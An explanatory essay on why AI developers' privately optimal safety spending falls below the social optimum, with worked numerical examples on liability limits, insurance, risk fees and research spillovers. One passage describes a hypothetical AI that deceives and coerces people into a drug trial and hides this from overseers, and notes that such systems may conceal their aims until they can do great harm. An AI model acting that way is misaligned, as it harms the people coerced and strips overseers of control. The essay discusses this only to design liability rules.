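# Why AI developers' privately optimal safety spending falls short of the social optimum

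## What the private and social optimum of safety spending are

Safety spending is the money, staff time and compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that an AI developer uses to reduce the chance or size of harm from its models. It includes testing before release, research on why models behave in unintended ways, monitoring of how customers use them, and security against theft and tampering. It also includes the sales a developer gives up when it holds back a finished model for testing. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make most of these decisions themselves, since few laws set a minimum.

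A company's private optimum is the amount of safety spending that is best for the company. The social optimum is the amount that is best for everyone the company affects, including its owners. Economists and AI researchers have offered several reasons to expect the private optimum to be lower, though a few have argued that the gap is small or that the private optimum is higher.

The field's main survey, the *International AI Safety Report*, has claimed since its first edition that developers' privately optimal safety spending falls short of the social optimum. That edition (Bengio, 2025), a survey by 96 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, argued mostly from the market's cost structure. Training a leading model costs a great deal (about $40 million for GPT-4, on one estimate), while answering one more query costs a few cents. In such markets the leader can take most of the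 customers, so developers have a strong incentive to skimp on tests if doing so puts them ahead. Bengio added that many harms fall on outsiders, as with pollution or tobacco, and that markets tend to underinvest when the consequences arrive late. The evidence came from other industries, such as early commercial airlines, which ran on thin margins and sometimes neglected safety procedures. The report acknowledged that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". It also allowed that a developer with a long view might worry more about its reputation than about its competitors.

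Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, put more weight on who gets hurt. They write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels" of risk mitigation. The mismatch is worst where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and where it lands on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. It's also unclear who would owe damages, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. The "may" is warranted because neither edition estimates how large the gap is, and much of what economists have added since consists of models, which can show how a gap would arise but don't measure it.

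### Whose losses count at the margin

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others rather than on the firm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles that might have had a brake fault. A brake failure can hurt the people in the car, who chose to buy it and will buy something else next time, or a pedestrian who never dealt with Volkswagen. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the pedestrian's injuries cost the carmaker very little.

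The expected loss from a harm is its probability times its size. At the private optimum, one more dollar of safety spending saves the developer exactly one dollar of its own expected losses. Below that level of spending, another dollar would save the developer more than a dollar, and above it, less. At the social optimum, one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected losses summed over everyone affected, so the two conditions differ only in whose losses are counted.

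Safety costs a developer more than the salaries of its safety staff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that must divide its chips among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. In Gan's reference case, 50 percent of compute goes to building more capable models, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. Raising the safety share means either worse service now or a delay to the next model. Askell and colleagues also count the possible loss of a first-mover advantage as a cost, and they expect companies to stop investing in responsible development once the next dollar would earn more elsewhere.

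The joint-profit optimum is a third benchmark, easy to confuse with the social optimum. It is the safety spending, or the speed of development, that would maximize the developers' combined profits. At that level of spending, one more dollar saves the developers as a group exactly one dollar. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures racing companies against this benchmark but notes that it isn't a social optimum, since it leaves out consumers' gains and outsiders' losses. What is good for an industry can be bad for everybody else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which every company in it would like to end but which benefits customers.

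A company can spend more on safety than is best for its industry's profits and still spend less than is best for society. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single language model provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits, but this result alone doesn't show that they invest enough for society.

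Under these definitions, the private and social optimum can coincide. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) gives the standard argument. If a company must pay damages equal to the harm it does to strangers, it saves a dollar in damages for every dollar of harm it prevents, so it will take appropriate care. Its prices also come to reflect the damages, so customers buy less of a dangerous product. Askell and colleagues argue similarly that market incentives should lead companies to invest the socially optimal amount in safety when markets work well and both companies and consumers know a product's expected harm. Anyone who claims that the two optima differ therefore needs to explain which of these conditions fails.

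### A worked example

Take one developer, worth $1 trillion, that trains one generation of a model. A catastrophe caused by the model would cost society $20 trillion, the developer's own loss included. With no safety spending the probability of the catastrophe is 2 percent. With spending of s billion dollars it is

2% × e^(−s/2)

which means that every $1.39 billion of spending cuts the remaining risk in half. All of these are made-up numbers, for illustration only. Nobody knows the true probability, the true loss or how fast spending lowers the risk. The value of the developer is at least the right order of magnitude. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), put it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with stock options and restricted stock included.

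Let L be the loss, in billions, that the decision-maker counts. The decision-maker wants the smallest total of spending and expected loss:

s + L × 0.02 × e^(−s/2)

One more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by (0.02 L / 2) × e^(−s/2) dollars. At the optimum this saving equals one dollar, so e^(s/2) = 0.02 L / 2, and taking logarithms gives

s = 2 ln(0.02 L / 2)

Society counts the whole $20 trillion, so L = 20,000 and the social optimum is s = 2 ln(200), or $10.6 billion. This leaves a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, or an expected loss of $2 billion, because removing more of the risk would cost more than it saves. For comparison, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure over the first six months of 2026 was almost $9 billion, according to Khaleej Times.

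| Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected loss ($ billion) | What the next dollar saves society | Spending plus expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 400 | $200 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 147 | $74 | 149 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 33 | $16 | 38 |
| 8 | 0.037% | 7.3 | $3.70 | 15.3 |
| 10.6 | 0.01% | 2.0 | $1.00 | 12.6 |
| 13 | 0.003% | 0.6 | $0.30 | 13.6 |

In this example, even a developer that spends $8 billion on safety spends too little, because the next dollar would save the developer and other people a total of $3.70. If the product's worst failure would instead cost society a total of $150 billion, with the same probabilities, the social optimum would be about $0.8 billion. It would be zero if the worst failure cost $100 billion or less. A gap between the private and social optimum means that the next dollar of safety spending is worth a different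 amount to the developer than to society, so the size of the safety budget alone isn't enough to show whether there is a gap.

The same goes for a budget that looks small beside the harm it is meant to prevent. Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002, for information security and under broad assumptions, that the best level of protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, a result that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to the control of AI agents. The 37 percent is 1/e, which also follows from the formula above. If x = 0.02 L / 2, optimal spending as a share of the initial expected loss is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when x = e, for a loss of about $272 billion. For the $20 trillion catastrophe, x is 200 and the share is only 2.6 percent. When stakes are very large and each dollar of safety spending greatly reduces the risk, early spending removes most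 of the risk at low cost, so the optimum is a small fraction of the harm at stake.

Suppose, in the example, that a catastrophe at this developer would also wipe out two rivals worth $1 trillion each. For the three companies together, L would be 3,000, and the safety spending that maximizes their joint profit would be 2 ln(30), or $6.8 billion. Even a perfectly coordinated industry would therefore spend almost $4 billion less than the social optimum.

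If some of the risk can't be eliminated, the socially optimal spending in the example changes fairly little, but the remaining risk is much higher. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same exponential form for the risk of human extinction, but assumes that part of the risk, half of it in the baseline, remains however much anyone spends. With an initial risk of 1 percent in the baseline and a range from 0 to 2 percent, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios. If half the risk in the example were also impossible to eliminate, the social optimum would fall only from $10.6 billion to 2 ln(100), or $9.2 billion, but the remaining risk would rise from 0.01 percent to 1.01 percent.

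The example makes two more important simplifications. First, it takes the decision to train the model as given, but a developer that doesn't pay for the harm it causes may also build and sell too much of a dangerous product, which is the other half of Shavell's argument. Second, it assumes that the developer and society know the same risk curve. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may be overconfident about their systems, in which case they will spend less on safety than is in their own interest. Better incentives alone would not correct that factual mistake.

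### Where the explanations enter the formula

Each explanation for a gap between the private and social optimum corresponds to a change in one term of the formula. The most direct change is a smaller L, because a developer that expects to bear only part of the $20 trillion counts only that part.

If the catastrophe would come years from now, the developer multiplies the loss L by a discount factor d between zero and one, which has much the same effect as a smaller L. Society may discount the future too, so only the developer's discounting beyond society's adds to the gap between the private and social optimums.

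Delay raises the price of safety. Let each dollar of safety spending cost the developer c dollars once it has counted the customers it loses to rivals by arriving later. Those customers don't vanish. A rival serves them, so from society's point of view most of that loss is a transfer. (Customers who have to wait for a better model are a real cost, and it belongs in society's sum too.) With both terms in place the developer's condition becomes

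s = 2 ln(0.02 × L × d / (2c))

When other companies can use a developer's safety research, each dollar spent on it also lowers the risk from those companies' models. The saving to society is then larger than the table shows, so the social optimum is above $10.6 billion, but the developer's own saving does not change. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a general version of this argument about tests of AI capability. A private producer captures only a fraction of a valid test's social value, so its marginal benefit is that fraction of society's, and it invests less than is socially optimal.

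In all of these cases, the size of the gap depends on one ratio. Suppose the last dollar the developer spends, on which it just breaks even, saves society k dollars. The developer then spends 2 ln(k) billion dollars less than the social optimum, which is $1.4 billion less at k = 2 and $4.6 billion less at k = 10. If several distortions act at once, their ratios multiply. The loss to society grows much faster than the shortfall in spending. Society's total cost exceeds its minimum of $12.6 billion by $0.6 billion at k = 2 and by $13.4 billion at k = 10, so in this example it is barely a problem if the developer counts half of what it should, but a serious one if it counts a tenth. The size of the gap therefore matters more than its existence, which is fairly easy to argue for.

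The oldest explanation, from law and economics, is about liability. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, studies injurers whose victims may never sue, or who could not pay in full if they did. Askell and colleagues note that a company whose losses stop at its ability to pay may underweight catastrophes. Economists who work on public goods hold the spillover account, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* is a recent example. The race account has the most adherents in AI, including Gan as well as Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh start from a public call to slow down by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and ask when profit-maximizing firms could slow to a safe pace without a government. They note that slowing would be easier if the firms counted any of society's losses. Bengio's point about late consequences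 belongs to the short-horizon account. For the financing account, scholars of corporate finance point to owners and managers who share in the gains from a gamble but not in the worst of its losses. Bengio makes a related point about companies so important that they expect a government rescue. The investor account comes from scholars of diversified or "universal" owners. These shareholders hold stakes across most of the economy and bear part of the harm themselves, so they should want a larger L than the company's managers use. Sceptics expect customers, reputation and courts to provide most of the incentive for safety already. Tsoy's model gives them some support, but only for everyday errors, because it leaves out catastrophic risk. Even for everyday errors, the provider of the underlying model may invest too little.

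## The liability account: harms larger than a developer can pay for

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but a court can't collect more than the company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay the damages a court would award. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, lists this first among his reasons why AI companies underinvest in safety. He notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina $125 billion, and he argues that someone could use an AI system to cause more harm than either. No single developer could pay for another pandemic, so most of the loss would stay with the victims.

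Steven Shavell set out the theory in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company with assets worth A may cause harm H. Under strict liability, where it owes damages whether or not it was careless, it pays H or A, whichever is smaller. It weighs each extra dollar spent on care against the fall in its expected payment. If H is larger than A, that payment is the probability of harm times A, so the size of H doesn't affect how much the company spends. A company with $1 trillion will therefore take the same care to prevent a $20 trillion disaster as a $2 trillion one.

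In the running example, the loss L that the developer counts falls from $20 trillion to $1 trillion, which is all the developer is worth. The safety spending that is best for the developer is then 2 ln(0.02 × 1,000 / 2), or $4.6 billion, instead of $10.6 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent instead of 0.01 percent. At that level of spending, one more dollar would save the developer $1 in expected losses and society $20. The table gives the same calculation for other values of L.

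| Loss the developer counts ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10.6 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 4,000 | 7.4 | 0.05% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 0.07% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.2% | 40 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 0.4% | 80 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 1% | 200 |
| 100 or less | 0 | 2% | 400 |

A startup worth $100 billion would spend nothing to prevent this catastrophe, because the first dollar it spent would reduce its expected losses by no more than a dollar. Higher damages wouldn't change that, since the company already stands to lose everything it has.

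Market value overstates what victims could recover. A developer's value is mostly a bet on future profits, and those may vanish after a disaster has driven away its customers and staff. But the owners would still lose the whole $1 trillion, and their loss is what affects spending beforehand. (Limited liability can also make owners prefer riskier projects, which is a separate problem of financing.)

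Much of the law uses negligence instead of strict liability. A developer that took reasonable care then owes nothing, however bad the outcome. Shavell showed that this rule can induce proper care even from a company that couldn't pay in full, because taking care exempts it from all liability. Suppose a court set reasonable care at the social optimum of $10.6 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion would choose to be negligent, because that would cost it only $4.6 billion in safety spending plus an expected payment of $2 billion. It would comply only if it were worth more than about $7.4 trillion. The court would also have to know what reasonable care is. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that a negligence rule would only make developers adopt well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

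### Harms that no court could compensate or trace

Courts could not enforce liability for some harms, no matter how rich the defendant was. Weil considers a catastrophe so disruptive that the legal system stops working, and human extinction is the limiting case. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential harm too, so a public guarantee would pay nobody. The developer would still lose its own $1 trillion, so L doesn't fall to zero, but the prospect of a lawsuit adds nothing to L.

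A developer may lose nothing from a harm that nobody can trace to it. Weil gives an example in which Meta releases a model openly, Chinese companies learn from it and get closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that. He also says that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, can't handle harms such as political disinformation and election interference.

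In the running example, suppose the victims of a catastrophe had only a 50 percent chance of proving who caused it. The developer would then expect to pay $500 billion in damages and would spend $3.2 billion on safety, leaving twice the risk that would remain if its limited assets were the only problem. Difficulty proving who caused a harm also weakens the incentive to prevent harms that a developer could easily afford. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for $10 billion of fraud committed with its model, but it has little reason to prevent fraud that nobody will trace to the company.

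### What oil drillers and polluters did

Other industries offer evidence on whether companies take more risks when bankruptcy limits their losses. In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's administrative records to measure the effect. If small drillers had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, the requirement should have changed their behavior most. Large drillers, who could already pay for most damage, serve as the comparison.

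*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, compares violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the requirement took effect. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers showed no meaningful change. Part of the improvement came from companies that cut production or closed, and the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production disappeared, and it may have cost society more than it was worth, which is the excess activity that Shavell's argument also predicts.

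Even with the requirement, Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells with no established owner, because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed (Texas Tribune, 2025). Companies can also sell a liability to someone who won't be able to pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of American wells and found that those with low revenue were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. The wells produced similar amounts after a transfer, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer could do something similar by licensing a risky model to small companies, if the law held only those companies responsible. Trout would make only developers liable, arguing that they can reduce the risk most cheaply. This would also prevent them from shifting liability to small companies.

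The pollution study, Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020), examines a change in the opposite direction. Superfund, an American law, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay when its subsidiary can't. Some regional courts had already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed little for plants in their areas. Akey and Appel compared those plants with plants in areas where parents had previously faced broader liability. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

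Over the next five years, ground pollution from the affected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce it. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most, which makes it hard to attribute the result to an unrelated difference between regions. In a study described by the Strategic Management Society, one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This evidence is weaker because companies that expect to pollute may also be the ones that add layers.

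The Texas and *Bestfoods* results both support Shavell's prediction that companies take more care when they have more to lose. The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. An average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million, and *Bestfoods* mattered only when a subsidiary couldn't pay. A 5 to 9 percent rise in pollution after such a partial change doesn't show how a developer would treat a possible loss 20 times its own value. AI developers have also never seen the catastrophe in question, whereas polluters know roughly what they're releasing.

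The *Bestfoods* result matters most for AI labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. In the running example, suppose a lab worth $1 trillion had a parent worth $4 trillion. If the parent were liable for the lab's harms, the group could lose up to $4 trillion and would spend $7.4 billion on safety. If the parent could leave a bankrupt lab's debts unpaid, spending would fall back to $4.6 billion. The Texas result applies less well to AI, because much of the improvement there came from production moving to companies that could afford to pay for the harm, and no AI developer could pay for a $20 trillion catastrophe.

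### Why insurance does not fill the hole

Texas drillers bought insurance because the law made them. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it voluntarily, as Shavell also argued in 1986, because much of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on strangers. In the running example, full cover at a fair price would cost the developer at least $12.6 billion in premiums and safety spending, compared with $6.6 billion if it stayed uninsured.

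Compulsory insurance takes away that choice, but the insurer has to be able to pay. An insurer with less than $20 trillion is judgment-proof too, because it can't lose more than it has. The insurer also has to estimate the risk. Texas insurers could look at a driller's finances and safety record, but there is no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge them the same, so insurance weakens the incentive to be careful.

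Major insurers have sought to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to 2025 reporting cited in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). The paper links these efforts to uncertainty about AI's harms and disagreement over how likely they are. Because these are ordinary business policies, the exclusions can affect losses far smaller than a catastrophe. Writing about catastrophe cover in October 2025, Friedman discussed what might follow "should such insurance become available".

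Weil would still require insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get coverage would have to raise enough capital to insure itself before deploying the model. He presents this as a way to involve a more cautious decision-maker. But if insurers keep refusing to cover AI, the requirement could amount to a ban on the most capable models. Someone who believes the risks are too large to insure may welcome that, but it would be an odd result for a policy meant to let developers weigh costs and benefits for themselves.

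### Charging for near misses

Because developers can't pay more than their assets, Weil's main proposal would make them pay for catastrophic risk in cases where they can still afford to. If a system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

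Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of AI could prove. Courts also hesitate to make punitive damages a high multiple of the actual harm, and in his example the multiple is 200. He replies that state courts can change these rules and that legislatures could do it faster. A clear statute would also affect developers before anyone had sued, since they change their behavior when they expect to pay.

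Trout considers the proposal too novel and thinks it may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be ad hoc and highly variable, and suspects that developers might see less risk in investing in good lawyers than in safety. Weil argues that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator who had to decide beforehand. This is a good answer to those who prefer regulation, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty a developer faces when it sets its safety budget.

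Near misses also have to be common enough. In the running example, a developer that spends $4.6 billion on safety leaves society with an expected loss of $40 billion, $38 billion of which is more than the developer could pay. If there were a 10 percent chance of a near miss that ended in court, damages of $380 billion would make the developer bear that $38 billion on average. If the chance were 1 percent, the damages would have to be $3.8 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Likewise, the $2 billion award in the clinical trial example covers the full risk only if deployments like this one always end in a lawsuit.

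Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly when warning shots are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent catastrophes, but he sees no strong reason to expect either problem. That seems too optimistic for the harms that worry him most. His example is meant to illustrate a system that conceals its aims until it can do a lot of damage, and such a system may produce few warning shots.

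Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. When a developer can't charge for some of a project's benefits, he prefers grants, tax credits or prizes to letting the developer impose the project's risks on others.

### Fees in advance and liability shared with rivals

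Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Developers would pay a fee based on the risk before each large training run, and the government would cover the damages if a disaster followed. Because developers pay in advance, the fee works even for harms that nobody could compensate afterwards. In the running example, a fee equal to society's expected loss would be $40 billion for a developer that spent $4.6 billion on safety. If the developer spent another $6 billion, the fee would fall to $2 billion.

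To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Respondents who expect most others to be honest score best by being honest themselves. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests filling most of the panel with independent experts, fining collusion, and leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Trout admits the method needs more testing. It rewards experts for saying what they believe, even if they share the same mistake.

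To close the gap in safety spending, the individual part of the fee also has to fall when a developer takes more precautions. Trout criticizes the American indemnity scheme for nuclear power because it set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by fixed numbers, which can't have encouraged operators to do much except build smaller plants. Trout also recommends a fee based on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, but a fee based on that alone would have the same flaw, since it would encourage smaller training runs but not safer ones.

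Weil rejects the nuclear model altogether. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators can owe, which lowers L in the running example. It also requires them to insure up to the cap and leaves the public to bear the rest. He thinks that makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but not as a way to prevent harm.

Friedman proposes that if one company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each of them was. He models this on the state guaranty funds that American insurers pay into, which cover claims when a member fails. He expects the companies to watch each other, agree on safety standards and share safety tools, because each might have to pay for the others' mistakes.

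One objection is moral hazard, since a developer might be less careful if its rivals shared the bill. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. He is reluctant to insist on this, because bankruptcy could end valuable safety work or hand a lab's staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. If rivals paid earlier, their payment could be a loan that the responsible company must repay. He also points out that developers already have moral hazard at the public's expense, and that rivals are better placed to object than the public is.

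But the scheme doesn't directly change what the responsible developer can lose. In the running example, it loses its $1 trillion either way and the spending that is best for it alone is still $4.6 billion, so any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals. Even with perfect cooperation, three developers worth $1 trillion each would spend only the $6.8 billion that maximizes their joint profit, although this would remove about three quarters of the avoidable cost to society. The scheme also relies on competitors being able to inspect each other's work and on courts finding the responsible company liable, a condition that Friedman stresses, so it can't help with harm that nobody can trace.

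### Combining liability with testing

Testing could reduce the problem by revealing the harm before a developer decides on a full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their side effects are harder to predict. The developer can first test the algorithm on a small group of users, which reveals its side effects exactly. Without regulation, the developer is too willing to skip the test and to release the algorithm. It releases the algorithm whenever the harm to one household is below the benefit u. With N households and a developer that suffers the same harm as each of them, releasing it is socially optimal only if that harm is below u / (N + 1).

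In this model, requiring a regulator's approval isn't enough, because the developer still designs an algorithm that is too novel. Unlimited liability gives the social optimum. Liability capped at the developer's revenue doesn't, because the developer can release an untested algorithm knowing that the cap limits what it would pay in the worst outcomes. But capped liability combined with compulsory testing gives the social optimum whenever testing is worthwhile. After the test, the developer knows how much harm the algorithm would do. If the damages would consume all its revenue, it has nothing to gain from a release, even though it wouldn't have to pay for the whole harm.

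Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) favored approval over liability. The 2026 version of the paper keeps that result but adds the assumption that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm. Even unlimited liability then fails, because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little. An upfront tax could correct this if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but developers would have a reason to feign pessimism because it would lower their tax. Under the best policy, the regulator decides how many people may use the algorithm in a first trial, then approves or withdraws it based on the results.

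Suppose the developer in the running example is too optimistic, believing that the initial chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent when it is really 2 percent. With unlimited assets and full liability, it would spend $7.8 billion on safety instead of $10.6 billion. With assets of $1 trillion, it would spend only $1.8 billion, leaving a true risk of 0.8 percent.

Part of the reversal comes from other changes to the model. In the 2023 model, approval failed because developers chose how novel to make their algorithms. The 2026 model begins with a finished algorithm, which removes this problem. Capped liability does worse in the 2026 model because a trial no longer reveals the harm exactly, and the cap still protects the developer from any harm the trial missed. An imperfect trial is probably more realistic for AI, since a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophe. But neither model covers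 a developer that both decides what to build and underestimates its dangers, so the case for approval without liability is weaker than the 2026 paper makes it look.

The newer result also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, requiring approval will block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them only slightly and can be made to pay. They favor testing and approval when the disagreement is large, harm is hard to trace, or developers couldn't pay for the damage.

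## The public-goods account: safety research that rivals can use

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused, and could afford to, might spend too little on safety research. Other companies can use what it learns, but it earns nothing from the harm they avoid as a result. Economists call this benefit to others a knowledge spillover.

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies fund too little basic research because the results are so often useful to someone else. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, cite this as one reason why publicly funded research may have higher social returns than private research. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that anyone can copy an idea once it is out. Ideas are also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. *Require Frontier AI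 Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies Arrow's argument to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as something that is available to everyone and that one user can enjoy without leaving less for others. They expect companies and countries to free-ride, investing less in safety because they can benefit from what others do. Safety knowledge fits this definition, but the chips, money and researchers needed to produce it do not, because they are scarce and whoever has them can keep them from everyone else.

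### Which safety work reaches rivals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a method that spread. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on their preferences. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, and companies have since refined it extensively. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it remains central to the leading systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can spread in the same way. Blomquist and colleagues note that such techniques eventually influence the whole field even if their owners restrict them for a while, partly because AI researchers usually post their work openly.

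Other safety work applies mainly to the developer's own models. If Anthropic spends a month testing one of its models, OpenAI learns little about its own models from the results, although it could copy the test. Guarding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, protects only that model. The public benefits when this stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model, but rivals learn nothing from it.

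A developer that cares only about its own losses should therefore prefer safety work whose benefits it can keep. Trout expects the worst shortage in exploratory research, such as designing systems that are safe from the start. That research has large upfront costs and may need scientific breakthroughs, while a small improvement to an existing method brings benefits sooner.

In 2024 Trout treated developers' limited assets as the main reason for underinvestment. In the 2025 paper, Trout was surprised to conclude that other problems, including spillovers, matter at least as much. But Trout was considering damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The catastrophe in the running example is a thousand times larger, so limited assets matter much more there.

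### Three developers that learn from each other

To isolate the spillover, suppose that three equal developers each bear all $20 trillion of the harm their own model might cause. Suppose also that each dollar one of them spends on safety protects each rival as well as 50 cents of the rival's own money would. A developer's protection P, in billions, is then its own spending plus half of what its two rivals spend. The chance of catastrophe at each developer is

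2% × e^(−P/2)

At P = 10.6, each developer still saves exactly one dollar by spending another dollar of its own, but rivals now provide half of the protection, so each developer spends only $5.3 billion.

Another dollar saves the three developers together twice what it saves the one that spends it, because each of the two rivals gets half as much benefit as the spender. The group does best if each developer keeps spending until its last dollar saves it only 50 cents. Protection is then 2 ln(400), or 12.0, and each developer spends $6.0 billion. This is the joint-profit optimum, and it is also the social optimum here because no harm falls on outsiders.

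The shortfall is $0.7 billion per developer, or 12 percent. It leaves each with a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 0.005 percent. The three developers together are only about $0.9 billion worse off, counting both spending and expected losses.

The shortfall is this small because returns fall exponentially. The last dollar a developer spends is worth twice as much to the group as to the developer, and another $1.39 billion of protection halves the value of the next dollar, which eliminates the shortfall.

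A flatter curve would widen the gap. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that the odds of avoiding a disaster rise as a power of the compute a developer spends on safety. They cite a few safety benchmarks that improved this way, but acknowledge that there is far less evidence for safety than for performance. Gan also assumes slower returns, at least in part, since quadrupling the share of compute for safety research makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. The table compares the exponential curve with two flatter ones.

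| Chance of catastrophe at protection P | Each developer spends ($ billion) | Joint optimum ($ billion) | Shortfall | Avoidable cost per developer ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% × e^(−P/2) | 5.3 | 6.0 | 12% | 0.3 |
| 2% / (1 + P) | 9.5 | 13.6 | 30% | 1.7 |
| 2% / √(1 + P) | 16.6 | 26.6 | 38% | 4.1 |

With the flattest curve, halving the risk takes about four times as much protection, so a lot of useful research remains undone when each developer stops. Early safety work may well follow the steep curve, because nobody had looked for the obvious problems yet, and later work may follow a flatter one.

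### Why secrecy could raise spending without lowering risk

In the example, spillovers make each developer spend less, but rivals' use of the research makes everyone's models safer. If all three developers kept their research secret, each would have to pay for all of its own protection, spending $10.6 billion, twice as much as with spillovers, for the same 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. Much of the extra money would go to repeating research a rival had already done.

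Secrecy would make the world less safe if developers couldn't double their spending, perhaps because experienced safety researchers were scarce. If each developer could spend at most $8 billion, secrecy would still raise its safety budget from $5.3 billion to $8 billion. But the chance of catastrophe would be 0.037 percent, more than three times as high as with sharing, so anyone who judged developers by their safety budgets would wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

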